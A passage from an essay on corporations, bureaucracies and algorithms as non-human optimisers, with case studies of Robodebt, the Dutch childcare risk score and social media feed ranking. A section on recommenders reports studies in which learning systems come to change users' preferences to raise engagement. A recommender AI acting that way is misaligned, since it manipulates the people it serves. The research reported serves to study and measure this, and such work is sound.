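*LLCs are slow AIs* (2017), Boing Boing's report on Stross's talk, names the writer Ted Chiang as someone else who saw companies as AI. Chiang had argued in BuzzFeed that the danger to civilisation was runaway capitalism rather than AI. The report also says that technology billionaires who dread runaway computers are really afraid of the businesses they nominally command.

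Scott Alexander (2018), in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, agrees that corporations and future AI systems are both "non-human optimizers", which pursue a goal and neglect most of what people value. Facebook's employees know that people enjoy seeing their friends in person, he writes, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. He denies, however, that the resemblance makes fear of AI absurd, and compares that inference to arguing that fusion power plants are impossible because stars already produce energy by fusion. Some of his readers replied that Chiang's real subject was capitalism, and that one can worry about both capitalism and AI.

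Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, points out that human members limit what an organisation can do, a difference that Alexander's post leaves aside. In *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation*, he discusses a 1999 chess match in which the world champion, Garry Kasparov, beat tens of thousands of people from around the world who voted on each move over the internet. Somebody in a crowd that size may think of a brilliant move, but the others have to recognise it. Miles concludes that on some tasks a company is only about as intelligent as its cleverest people.

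On other tasks, a corporation far surpasses individual people. *Are corporations superintelligent*, an explainer from AISafety.info, says that companies excel at work that splits into many human-sized pieces, such as designing every part of a smartphone or selling coffee in thousands of places at once. They gain much less on work that people have to do in sequence. *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity* reports that the AI researcher Luke Muehlhauser doubts that organisations are versatile enough to count as potential superintelligences.

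These limits make a company a poor guide to what a superintelligent machine could do, but they matter much less for steering, because even a thermostat can steer.

Consciousness matters even less here, but philosophers have considered whether an organisation might be conscious. In *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (2015), Eric Schwitzgebel starts from the materialist view that consciousness arises from matter organised in the right way. Most materialists would accept that an alien could be conscious even if its brain consisted of separate parts that exchanged signals. The people of the United States also exchange enormous amounts of information, and together they monitor and defend the country. Schwitzgebel finds no good reason for a materialist to consider the alien conscious but not the country. He leaves open whether this is a reason to think the United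 States is conscious or a reason to doubt materialism.

List replied in *What Is It Like to Be a Group Agent?* (2018) that an organisation can be an agent without having any experiences. He draws on the theory that consciousness requires tightly integrated information, and people in a group share far less information with one another than the parts of a brain do. Both arguments depend on disputed theories of consciousness.

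### Seeing the world through a form

A company or a government can direct millions of people only if it ignores most of what there is to know about them. Danzig (2022), a former US Navy secretary, argues in *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences* that all three systems work this way. He says they reduce the world to narrow inputs, such as digits, boxes on a form or prices. They then look for patterns in those inputs without needing to know what causes them, as someone can use a barometer to predict rain without understanding the weather. He exempts senior officials, who may think about causes. He also believed that machines could not form humanlike concepts, but that part of his argument is out of date.

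For example, a housing office might give a family ten points for each child and twenty for sharing a bathroom. The form has no box for the grandmother next door who looks after the children, so the office won't know about her. If it moves the family across town to a bigger flat, it will record a success even though the family has lost her help.

Narrow inputs can also favour people who know how to exploit them. In nineteenth-century Chicago, grain traders sorted wheat into a few grades so that buyers in distant cities didn't have to inspect it. Suppose the top grade allowed 2 per cent dirt. A farmer whose wheat contained 3 per cent would get a lower price. The owner of a grain elevator, where farmers sold their crops, could mix that wheat with an equal amount containing 1 per cent and sell it all as top grade. Farmers believed the elevator owners were cheating them, but found it hard to organise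 against a system that looked technical.

The same narrowness protects people from favouritism, because an official who sees only the form cannot help a cousin or punish an enemy. Danzig quotes the sociologist Max Weber, who wrote that bureaucracy works by excluding love and hatred from official business. Runciman told Lewis that "we are very lucky" to live under impersonal states and corporations, because personal rule is inefficient, corrupt and dangerous. But he also thinks these organisations, which control nuclear weapons and most of the world's industry, "are the things that will kill us".

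Danzig calls these systems intelligent, a word that others avoid. Cosma Shalizi (2010), in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, argues that the Singularity had already happened by 1918, when markets and bureaucracies had grown into vast systems for processing information. He writes that they have a "drive" to expand, but that words such as "purpose" would make them sound too human. *Shoggoths amongst us* (Farrell, 2023), which extends an article Farrell wrote with Shalizi for The Economist, compares markets, bureaucracies, democracy and language models to shoggoths, the shapeless monsters in H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories. Farrell says that none of these systems can make choices on its own behalf. He compares their apparent will to the message on a Ouija board, which several people's hands spell out together but which seems to come from someone else.

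Farrell and Shalizi have since developed this into an account of AI as a social technology, a way of reorganising relations between people. A language model connects its users with the people who wrote the texts it was trained on, much as a price connects a can maker with a tin miner. They argue that researchers should study what each technology leaves out of its summaries and who benefits from the omissions, as the elevator owners did. They think it is a mistake to see large models as agents in the making. This view is more persuasive for a model that only answers questions than for one that carries out long tasks by itself.

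Their comparison with a Ouija board suits a market better than it suits a company. The participants in a market have no procedure for noticing that their choices conflict and agreeing on a correction. The bakery's directors can do both, and they can record the decision, which their successors will inherit.

### Why people stop noticing

Danzig also suggests why people might fail to recognise such systems. He thinks people call something artificial mainly when it is new. In the Middle Ages a foot or a heaping portion was a normal measure in a local market, but exact, impersonal units later replaced them. The economic historian Robert Heilbroner, whom Danzig quotes, described the arrival of the market system as an agony that lasted from the thirteenth century into the nineteenth. People still argue about what markets and bureaucracies do, but few now call them unnatural. According to Danzig,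 this is because we grew up with them, as we did with roads and electric light.

This explanation is better than Sosa Valle's because it is testable. If Danzig is right, people should be most aware of a system just after it arrives, and those who grew up before it should notice it more than those born later. His evidence is historical examples and quotations rather than surveys, and it concerns unease more than knowledge. Someone who no longer complains about a noisy refrigerator may have stopped hearing it, or may still hear it and not mind. Likewise, people who are no longer uneasy about a system may still recognise it.

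People may also notice an effect and attribute it to the wrong cause. Lewis told Runciman that we want Mark Zuckerberg to be sitting beside a big dial marked "racism" that he turns up and down on Facebook, when the real cause may be a system too complicated for anyone to understand. *Vico's Singularity*, another essay by Farrell, describes an impulse to fill such systems with gods and demons. But sometimes a person is responsible for the effect. Lewis pointed out that after Elon Musk bought Twitter, he changed its algorithm to favour users who paid him.

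Companies are in one respect the least hidden of the systems discussed so far, because the law has long treated them as persons. Stross quotes the eighteenth-century lawyer Stewart Kyd, who defined a corporation as many individuals united in one body that can own property, make contracts, sue, and outlast its members. Anyone who has signed an employment contract with a company has recognised it as a legal person.

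However, recognising something in law is different from recognising it as an agent. Hobbes thought that a church, a hospital or a bridge could have a legal representative who acted in its name to keep it in repair, and this didn't require anyone to think that the bridge had a mind. A court can likewise hold the bakery to its lease without asking whether most of the directors wanted the shop. People know that companies exist and act, but they may overlook that a company can do something that no individual in it chose. A customer who assumes that the bakery opened its second shop because the directors wanted to would be wrong, even though nobody had hidden anything from her.

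### The five questions

Companies seem to defend their revenue against disturbances, though selection explains part of the pattern. States try to hold many things steady, including prices, borders and public order. They can act only on the information that reaches them, so Powers's warning about controlling a reading applies to them too. In Maoist China, provincial officials exaggerated harvests, the central authorities took grain based on those figures, and more than 30 million people starved.

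Companies and states revise their own rules more deliberately than the common law or the price system does. A board can change how it votes, and a parliament can amend the law that governs elections. People cast all the votes, but the rules determine whose votes count and what effect they have.

Corporations and states also plan, so they are the first of these systems that might have a will. Budgets and strategy papers normally express the aims of the people who wrote them. But if the bakery adopts a five-year plan for a shop that most of its directors oppose, the plan is hard to attribute to anyone but the bakery. States are usually less unified. During the Second World War, the US War Production Board had to weigh the army's needs against those of civilians without an agreed scale for comparing them. Much of government consists of offices that adjust to one another without sharing a plan.

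Companies protect themselves by lobbying, and sometimes by gaining influence over their regulators. Stross mentions that in 2017 the head of the American telecommunications regulator was a former lawyer for Verizon, a large telephone company. There is an innocent reason for such appointments, he adds, which is that few people outside an industry understand it. Nor is self-protection very reliable. Runciman says that these organisations live longer than people, but by Stross's figures the typical lifespan of a company in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, fell from 60 years in the 1950s to less than 20. (Some of those companies will have merged with others rather than closed.)

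Governments can stop companies. Facebook planned a currency called Libra, which never launched. Runciman says the US Treasury stopped it at once, though the project continued under another name until 2022. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* lists as an open question whether any method of controlling an organisation keeps working as the organisation becomes more capable.

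Stopping a state is much harder, since the people with the best means of doing so generally work for it. Courts and elections can correct it, but a government agency may go on applying an unlawful rule for years, as Australia's did with its automated welfare debts. Runciman argues that electing a saner president would not be enough to prevent nuclear war, because a launch order works only if a whole organisation stands ready to carry it out. The officers, procedures and missiles remain in place when voters replace the president.

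## Robodebt, Australia's automated welfare debts

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used an automated system, now known as Robodebt, to demand money from people who had received welfare benefits. The name suggests that a machine was to blame. A public inquiry, two court judgments and an anti-corruption investigation have traced who proposed the system, who approved it and who defended it. Few automated systems are so well documented, which makes it easier to tell how much of the steering came from the rule and how much from the people around it.

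### How the rule made a debt

Many Australian benefits shrink as the recipient earns more. Since July 2010 the law has required officials to apply the income test to each fortnight separately, so people with irregular work may qualify for a different amount every two weeks. The judge who approved the first settlement for Robodebt's victims, Murphy (2021), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, describes how the system looked for people who had received too much:

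1. It took a person's pay from tax office records and spread it evenly over the fortnights.
2. It compared this average with the income the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits.
3. If the comparison suggested an overpayment, it sent a letter asking the person to confirm or correct the figures by a certain date.
4. If the person sent too little evidence or none, it treated the average as real income, recalculated the benefit and demanded the difference.

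Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights. She then loses her job and spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on a benefit of A$500, which falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above A$100. She earns nothing in that time, reports this, and correctly receives the full A$500. The system spreads her annual pay of A$26,000 evenly across the year, assigning A$1,000 to every fortnight, including those when she had no job. On that income her benefit would be 500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$50. The system therefore calculates that she was overpaid A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights on the benefit, and bills her for A$5,850.

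The same arithmetic could miss money that people did owe. Suppose a man on the same benefit for 13 fortnights secretly earns A$600 in each, and has no job for the rest of the year. He has received A$250 too much each time, or A$3,250 in all. Averaging spreads his pay over the whole year, at A$300 a fortnight, which gives a debt of only A$1,300.

The woman would have had to prove that she did not earn the money. Murphy notes that people often struggled to find payslips and bank statements from years earlier, and the system checked payments as far back as 2010–11. If she failed, the government could take the debt from her later benefits, her tax refund or her bank account, or use private debt collectors.

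The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,100 each. It collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the judgment on the second settlement, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026). When officials recalculated some of the debts properly, they found that the person owed at least as much as the government had collected. But averaging alone gave the government no legal basis for demanding any of the money.

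### Five years of warnings

The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, came up with the scheme in late 2014. The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, asked its own lawyers about it. They replied that, under the law, benefits depended on what people actually earned each fortnight, so averaging might not comply. In February 2015 a briefing for ministers repeated the warning and said the scheme would need a change in the law.

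By 3 March the proposal drafted for cabinet no longer included the warning. It did not mention averaging, stated that no legislation was needed, and falsely stated that the government would go on assessing income in the same way. A cabinet committee approved it on 25 March as part of a package that was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

This account comes from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), the public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, whose findings Beach quotes at length. The commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", a verdict Albanese repeated in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

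By the end of 2016 the public was complaining that the debts were inaccurate and possibly unlawful. Human Services paused the system in January 2017 to improve how it dealt with people, but kept the averaging. In April the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, concluded that the system complied with the law, and it started up again.

Meanwhile, people who appealed were winning. By 30 May 2017 the Administrative Appeals Tribunal had rejected averaging in about 29 cases, but each decision bound the government only in that person's case. The government neither accepted the tribunal's view nor appealed to a court for a ruling that would apply to everybody. Murphy thought that either step would have prevented much of the hardship. The royal commission later recommended that the departments keep track of important tribunal decisions and that the tribunal's successor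 publish them.

In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, a senior government lawyer, advised that averaging did not comply with the law. On 27 November, in the test case *Amato v The Commonwealth of Australia*, the government agreed to a court declaration that a debt based on averaging was invalid. It later cancelled the other debts and promised refunds. Prime Minister Scott Morrison, who had taken the scheme to cabinet as social services minister, apologised in June 2020, according to an overview by the financial regulator APRA (2024).

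Refunds could not undo all the harm. Hundreds of people wrote to the court about the first settlement, and many described anxiety, financial hardship and shame at being taken for welfare cheats. One mother said her son had killed himself after the government demanded money she believed he did not owe. Beach refers to many documented deaths connected with the debts.

The first settlement, in 2021, added A$112 million to the refunds. Murphy saw little evidence at the time that ministers or senior officials had known the system was unlawful, and recalled the saying that a stuff-up is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy. The royal commission later released thousands of documents, many of which the victims' lawyers had never seen. Two victims used them to challenge the settlement, alleging that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared whether it was.

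The government agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million more, and Beach approved the deal in June 2026. About 125,000 people will share A$475 million of it, tax free, according to AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. They can take a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750, or have their losses assessed, in which case the money may not arrive until July 2028.

The New Daily (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The cancelled debts and the two settlements add up to almost exactly that amount, so the figure probably includes about A$1 billion that the government never collected and had no right to claim.

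### Whether the algorithm did it

The false debts came from a rule that people chose, not from the use of software to apply it. If clerks with calculators had followed the same rule, they would still have billed the woman in the example A$5,850. Software that used her actual pay for each fortnight would have billed her nothing.

People could also have stopped the scheme. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), which investigated six people referred by the royal commission, concluded that competent independent legal advice would very likely have stopped cabinet from approving the scheme without a change in the law. The New Daily (2023) reported the royal commission's finding that the scheme would probably have ended in early 2017 if Christian Porter, a later minister, had promptly asked for advice on its legal basis.

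The software did increase the scale. Before Robodebt, officials had sometimes averaged a person's income as a last resort, after looking for better evidence from employers and others. The automated system skipped that search. The February 2015 briefing linked averaging and the move online to 866,857 planned checks and savings of about A$1 billion. Searching for evidence by hand in that many cases would have been slow and expensive.

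The royal commission kept its findings about the six people in a sealed chapter, which the National Anti-Corruption Commission has now summarised alongside its own conclusions:

| Person | Royal commission, 2023 | Anti-Corruption Commission, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Withnell, manager at Human Services | Helped write the cabinet proposal and did nothing to ensure that it disclosed averaging | Corrupt: deliberately misled Social Services officials in 2015 |
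| Serena Wilson, senior official at Social Services | Knowingly misled the Ombudsman in 2017 | Corrupt: intentionally misled the Ombudsman |
| Catherine Halbert, senior official at Social Services | Knowingly misled the Ombudsman in 2017 | Not corrupt |
| Annette Musolino, chief lawyer at Human Services | Dishonestly held back legal advice in 2017 and overstated the case for averaging in 2018 | Not corrupt |
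| Kathryn Campbell, head of Human Services | Knew that cabinet was being misled in 2015, and hid the legal problem from the Ombudsman in 2017 | Not corrupt |
| Scott Morrison, minister for social services | Allowed cabinet to be misled by failing to ask an obvious question | Not corrupt |

In 2024 the National Anti-Corruption Commission decided to take no action. It opened the second investigation only after its own watchdog found that the head of the commission had mishandled a conflict of interest. The commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution, because a criminal court could not use their key admissions and the remaining evidence was too weak. It agreed that there had been serious maladministration, so clearing someone of corruption did not mean it approved of what they did.

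The two inquiries disagree most clearly about Morrison. In February 2015 he signed a briefing saying the law would have to change, and in March he took a proposal to cabinet saying it would not. The royal commission thought he should have asked why. The National Anti-Corruption Commission replied that departments often settled their differences while drafting a proposal, and ministers relied on the final version. His portfolio had 51 proposals in that budget. The anti-corruption commission added that if he had asked, officials would probably have assured him that they now understood the scheme better. Morrison welcomed the outcome in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* (2026).

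This is a good defence against a charge of dishonesty, but it also describes an alarming way for cabinet to work. The minister trusted the departments' signatures, and other ministers trusted a summary from the finance department. The National Anti-Corruption Commission said finance officials must have understood that the savings depended on averaging, but they saw no problem with the proposal. Withnell's deception doesn't fully explain what happened, because by the time cabinet approved the scheme, two of the officials he had misled knew that it involved averaging and had persuaded themselves that it was legal.

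People therefore did the steering, though no one person directed all of it. The rule determined the outcome of hundreds of thousands of cases, but officials and ministers chose the rule, left the warning out of the proposal and kept the system running after the tribunal ruled against it.

### The Dutch risk score

From 2013 to 2019 the Dutch tax authority used software to help choose whom to investigate, rather than to calculate what they owed. A machine-learning model scored applications for childcare benefit, and officials checked the highest-scoring ones by hand. The authority had trained the model on earlier applications that officials had found to be correct or incorrect. One of the model's risk indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

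A high score did not create a debt by itself. Officials often demanded a whole year's benefit back, sometimes tens of thousands of euros, because a document was missing or a parent had not paid a small contribution. They read the law as all or nothing, and the highest administrative court supported that reading until October 2019. The scandal affected tens of thousands of parents, and the government resigned over it in January 2021.

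Anyone who knew Robodebt's rule could check its arithmetic, but the Dutch model gave officials no reason for a high score. An official who opened a file knew only that the model had rated it as risky. A learned model can also reinforce its own past selections. Suppose two equally large groups make mistakes in 10 per cent of their applications, but officials check 200 applications from the first group and 50 from the second. They will find 20 mistakes in the first group and 5 in the second. A model trained only on known mistakes would rate the first group as four times as risky, while one that also counted the correct applications would rate the groups equally.

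In both countries, the harshest step was a legal interpretation that people had adopted and could have changed. But the Dutch model had more independent influence than Robodebt, because nobody had specified exactly which families it should select.

### Algocracy and rule by nobody

The philosopher John Danaher uses the word algocracy for government in which algorithms structure or limit human decisions. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), he argues that public decisions are legitimate only if people can take part in them and understand how they are made. Algorithms may sometimes make better decisions than people, which is a reason to use them, but citizens can't question the results if nobody can follow how they were reached. Danaher doubts that either banning such systems or making them more transparent would fully solve the problem.

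The Dutch score is a better example of this threat than Robodebt. Robodebt's averaging was no better than a human decision and was not hard to understand, and tribunal members saw what was wrong with it 29 times. Publishing the formula would have helped people to argue against it, but people had already won that argument repeatedly. The tribunal members could not make the government apply their conclusion to everyone else.

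In *On Violence* (1970), the political theorist Hannah Arendt described a similar danger that didn't involve computers. She called bureaucracy "rule by nobody" because it spreads responsibility over so many offices that no one can be held accountable for what the government does. She considered this especially tyrannical because the people who suffer under it have nobody to confront.

Robodebt partly fits Arendt's description of rule by nobody. A recipient who phoned to complain could not reach anyone who had chosen the formula, and two long inquiries disagreed about who was to blame. But the inquiries did identify who wrote the cabinet proposal and who answered the Ombudsman. Arendt thought that a trial can turn a cog back into a person, because a court has to ask what the defendant did. Rule by nobody may therefore last only until a person or body with enough power demands the documents,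 which took seven years in this case.

Lazar (2024), in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, also traces responsibility back to people. He argues that, for now, dealing with a company or a bot means dealing with the people who steer the company or design and deploy the bot. He thinks rule by algorithm can be justified if its aims are good, its procedures are fair and whoever uses it has the authority to do so. Recovering genuine overpayments is a reasonable aim, but Robodebt made people disprove debts that the government had no legal authority to claim.

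### Removing the clerks

In *Algorithms and Posthuman Governance*, Hughes (2018) doubts there is anything new to fear. He argues that bureaucracies were always algorithms, and that automating them only removes the clerks and the paper. On this view, even "an eye for an eye" is an algorithm, and a government that spends more when unemployment rises is running a feedback loop. (Danzig's comparison of bureaucracies with AI rests on a similar idea.) Hughes thinks critics who blame the technology are excusing the political system behind it.

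He also welcomes the change. He writes that software can be cheaper, faster and less prejudiced than officials, and cites a hiring program that chose 26 per cent more African American and Hispanic candidates than human recruiters did. He admits that sentencing software has been less successful, because the crime records it relies on reflect a racist society. His ideal is a machinery of government with no consciousness or will of its own, since a machine with its own interests might pursue them at the expense of the people it governs. He also wants citizens to have better tools for monitoring governments and taking part in their decisions.

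The findings about Robodebt support much of this. Clerks had already used averaging, and the worst decisions were political and legal. But along with the paper, automation removed the clerk who used to look for better evidence before resorting to an average. A clerk may also notice that the woman in the example had no job in October, and may complain to a manager after the tenth such case. Not every clerk would, and managers can ignore complaints. Still, the royal commission valued front-line staff's knowledge enough to recommend that the agency consult them on new programs. Robodebt also shows that a system can do great harm without a will, so Hughes's ideal machine would still need the democratic oversight he calls for.

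The royal commission recommended that the government tell people in plain language when it automates decisions, give them a clear way to have a decision reviewed, and let independent experts examine the rules. It also recommended that a public body monitor such systems. In September 2026, *No more Robodebt* (Wright, 2026) reported that automated decisions were spreading through aged care and disability services, and that a private member's bill would require transparency, human oversight and a right to review.

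### The five questions

Like a control system, Robodebt measured a gap and acted on it, but it did not hold payments at the amounts the law allowed. For someone with irregular work, average and reported income would differ even if every payment had been correct. In the example, the rule would take A$5,850 from someone who had received the right amount. By Powers's test, it had a very large effect on people without steering their payments towards the correct level.

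The formula did not adjust based on its results. Officials changed some of the procedures around it in 2017 but did not drop averaging in response to the tribunal's decisions. By contrast, training the Dutch score on officials' earlier findings could change which families it selected.

People did all the planning, including forecasting savings and setting deadlines. The formula's only model of a person's working life was the assumption that pay never changes.

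People, not the software, repeatedly protected the scheme. The legal warning was removed from the cabinet proposal in 2015, and the Ombudsman was given a misleading account in 2017. If the scheme's survival is the suspected controlled variable, this resembles the pattern that Powers's test is meant to detect. However, the National Anti-Corruption Commission's findings are evidence against a single plan. The two officials it found corrupt worked in different departments and deceived different people two years apart, and some of their colleagues honestly believed that averaging was lawful.

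People eventually stopped Robodebt, about two months after the Solicitor-General's advice. Public criticism had begun nearly three years earlier, so exposing the rule was not enough to end it. A recipient who had kept her old payslips had a better chance of escaping it on her own.

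## Algorithms that rank social media feeds

Unlike Robodebt's formula, which stayed the same whatever it did to people, the software that ranks social media posts keeps learning from users' reactions. This makes it a better candidate for a system that steers by itself. It also affects what people hear about politics. Half of American adults get news from social media at least sometimes, according to Pew Research Center figures cited in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026).

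### How a feed puts posts in order

Feeds used to show posts from the accounts a person followed, newest first. Most platforms now use an algorithm to choose and order them. A model estimates from past behaviour how likely the user is to react to each post in various ways, such as liking it or commenting on it. The platform gives each kind of reaction a weight and calculates

score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a comment × chance of a comment) + …

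The posts with the highest scores go to the top.

Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and the platform is deciding how much a comment should count:

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score if a comment counts 2 | Score if a comment counts 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A neighbour's new puppy | 20% | 1% | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| An angry post about parking | 6% | 5% | 0.16 | 0.56 |

With the user's tastes unchanged, the puppy ranks first if a comment counts for 2 likes, and the parking row ranks first if a comment counts for 10. The order reverses once a comment counts for more than 3.5 likes.

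People at the company choose the weights, but the probabilities come from a model that nobody wrote by hand. Like the Dutch risk score, such a model can reinforce its own mistakes. If it wrongly predicts that someone dislikes puppies, the feed will show that person few of them, and the model will receive little data that could correct the error.

### A machine with people inside it

Cristianini, Scantamburlo and Ladyman (2021) argue in *The social turn of artificial intelligence* that a platform and its users together form a "social machine", and that some social machines are agents.

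In a social machine, people do some of the work and a standard interface limits how they interact. Assembly lines and bureaucracies are older examples. The people involved don't need to know what the machine does. In the ESP game, two strangers who can't communicate look at the same picture online and score points if they type the same word. The best strategy is to type a word that describes the picture, so people playing for fun end up labelling huge numbers of images. Similarly, people who just want to watch a video also provide YouTube with data on which videos hold viewers' attention.

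Cristianini and his co-authors set three conditions:

1. An agent can choose among several actions, and something in its environment depends on the choice.
2. It is autonomous if its own internal processes make the choice, in a way that depends on its present and past dealings with the environment. A clerk who always does exactly what she is told is not autonomous in this sense.
3. It is goal-driven if its choices achieve some outcome better than random choices would.

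Somebody else may have set the goal. All American eels migrate to the Sargasso Sea, but each eel still finds its own way there.

A video recommender meets all three conditions, since it picks from millions of videos, bases its choice on what it has learned, and gets people to watch more than a random selection would. But the conditions are easy to meet. *Social Machinery and Intelligence*, a preprint of the argument, counts a thermostat as an autonomous agent.

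A recommender that keeps learning would act differently if its actions had different effects, so it also passes the stricter test that the thermostat failed. If viewers started skipping the cookery videos they used to finish, it would show them fewer, whereas a recommender with a frozen model would carry on as before.

It is less clear that the users belong inside the agent. If they do, their clicks are internal events and cannot meet the first condition, which requires an effect on something outside the agent, such as advertisers' spending. Treating the users as the software's environment is simpler and predicts the same behaviour. The idea of a social machine still helps explain where the software's knowledge comes from. The software can find funny videos without understanding jokes because people have already watched those videos to the end.

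It is also difficult to identify the system's goal. The 2021 paper defines an agent's goal as the net effect of its choices, following the management theorist Stafford Beer, who held that "the purpose of a system is what it does". This definition counts every side effect as a goal, so if a feed makes people angry, anger is one of its goals. A better method is to look for situations in which the suspected side effect no longer serves the suspected goal. If angry posts stopped attracting clicks, a feed trained to attract clicks would stop promoting them, which would show that the anger had been a by-product.

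### Regulating people with scores

*On Social Machines for Algorithmic Regulation* (Cristianini and Scantamburlo, 2019), an earlier paper by two of the three authors, considers whether social machines could govern whole societies. It examines a 2013 proposal by the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly, who thought that feedback could regulate many activities better than laws and inspectors do. His example was ride-hailing apps, where passengers rate their drivers and the apps remove those who give poor service. A regulator working this way would need a clear goal, constant measurement of whether it was meeting that goal, and a way to adjust the rules.

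Cristianini and Scantamburlo point out that engineers need the same things to build a control system. In O'Reilly's version, a score with rewards attached does the job of the thermostat's heater. They think this could make regulation cheaper and more flexible, but they also see several dangers:

- Whoever sets the formula for the score can steer everyone it covers. The intermediary would also be "the best-informed player" in every interaction, much like the state in Dubarle's governing machine.
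- A score measures only a stand-in for what people care about. After university rankings became important, some universities hired "ranking managers" and changed their internal rules to improve their position.
- Leaving gets harder as the system grows. The first tenant without a score loses nothing, but once every landlord asks for one, the last tenant without a score may have nowhere to live.

No country had such a system at the time. China's national social credit scheme used blacklists rather than scores, and software did not impose the penalties automatically. Suining county did give each citizen 1,000 points and deduct 50 for a drunk-driving conviction, but it stopped sorting citizens into classes from A to D after criticism in the state media.

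A feed rewards people who post by giving them an audience, though it has no official score for good conduct. A politician who reaches more people with insults than with policies has a reason to write more insults, even if nobody at the platform wants that.

### Serving users or changing them

A feed can get more clicks by learning people's tastes, and could also do so by changing them. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied when a learning system would discover the second method. They note that even a system judged only on how well it predicts clicks would benefit if its users became more predictable.

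A system that considers only its immediate reward has no reason to change people for the sake of later rewards. To test whether such systems stay short-sighted, the researchers used a game in which a program chooses to cooperate or defect in each round. Defecting scores half a point more than cooperating in the current round but lowers the next round's score by a full point. Always cooperating averages 0 points per round, and always defecting averages −0.5. The researchers had set the programs to maximise only the current round's score, so the programs should have defected.

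With ordinary training, they did. The researchers then trained several programs side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large groups, the programs often learned to cooperate, although none of them had been built to look ahead. This selection produced behaviour that looks like planning. Companies that test many versions of a feed and keep the most successful one could produce a similar effect by accident.

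The researchers also simulated a news site. They assumed that seeing a topic at the top of the page always increases a reader's interest in it, and that readers who dislike the top story visit less often. Selection among the programs improved their predictions sooner, but it also made readers' interests drift faster and further. After a few hundred steps, the audience usually consisted of a single type of reader. Moving the programs between different copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from the changes it had made, largely solved the problem in the game but not on the news site.

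Some recommenders are deliberately trained to account for how their recommendations affect later viewing. Suppose a man watches for 30 minutes a day if his feed shows gardening and 20 if it shows politics, but after a month of politics he would watch it for 60 minutes a day because he had become so absorbed in it. Over 100 days, gardening brings in 3,000 minutes. Politics brings in 600 minutes in the first 30 days and 4,200 in the next 70, for a total of 4,800. A recommender that maximised each day's viewing would choose gardening, while one that maximised the 100-day total would choose politics.

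*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) reports this kind of behaviour in experiments with simulated users. The far-sighted recommender pushed everyone's preferences towards the same point, and the short-sighted one did so less strongly. With random recommendations, preferences stayed more varied and drifted the other way. On the researchers' measure of unwanted change, the far-sighted recommender did 35 per cent worse than the short-sighted one, which did 40 per cent worse than a version that they penalised for changing people's preferences. The penalised version still kept users engaged.

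Researchers have suggested that companies use records of past behaviour to predict how a new recommender would change its users before releasing it. Deciding which changes are unwanted is harder. Someone who comes to love opera because of a recommendation may be glad of the change, but comparing the recommender's effects with those of random recommendations could still flag it as unwanted.

In both studies, the researchers decided in advance how the simulated users would respond. The results show that if people change in the way the researchers assumed, some training methods will exploit it. These results are not evidence that real platforms do this, and Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulation of preferences happens in practice.

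### Telling people to go to bed

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes an experiment on a major short-video platform that wanted to discourage late-night use. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised the scores of short videos in which celebrities encouraged viewers to rest, but only for a randomly chosen group of users.

In the campaign week, those users' late-night use of the platform rose by 14.75 per cent and their total use by 2.18 per cent, compared with the control group. Some of the increase lasted for weeks after the platform stopped boosting the videos.

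Luo and colleagues think the algorithm had underestimated how much some users liked celebrities. It had shown them few celebrity videos, so it had little evidence that it was wrong. The campaign supplied that evidence, and the algorithm then recommended more similar content.

On this explanation, the algorithm found an existing taste rather than creating a new one. The random assignment makes the rise in use fairly certain, but it is harder to rule out that a week of celebrity videos created some of the interest. The experiment also does not show that the algorithm resisted an attempt to reduce use, because the reminders themselves seem to have been entertaining. A better test of steering would be to remove something popular, such as football clips, and see whether the algorithm found a substitute that brought viewing back up.

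### Experiments on political opinions

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, gave a random sample of users a chronological feed instead of the ranked one for three months. The study had more than 20,000 participants on each platform, and Andrew Guess and colleagues published the results in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023). People with the chronological feed spent less time on the platforms and saw a different mix of political posts, but the researchers detected no effect on their political attitudes or on polarisation.

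Gauthier and colleagues ran a similar experiment on X, formerly Twitter, in the summer of 2023, without the company's help. They paid 4,965 active American users to spend about seven weeks on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, chosen at random. About a quarter of them had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could study the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off. The table gives the changes in percentage points:

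| Outcome | Switching on | Switching off |
|---|---|---|
| Shares Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Thinks the criminal investigations of Donald Trump are unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

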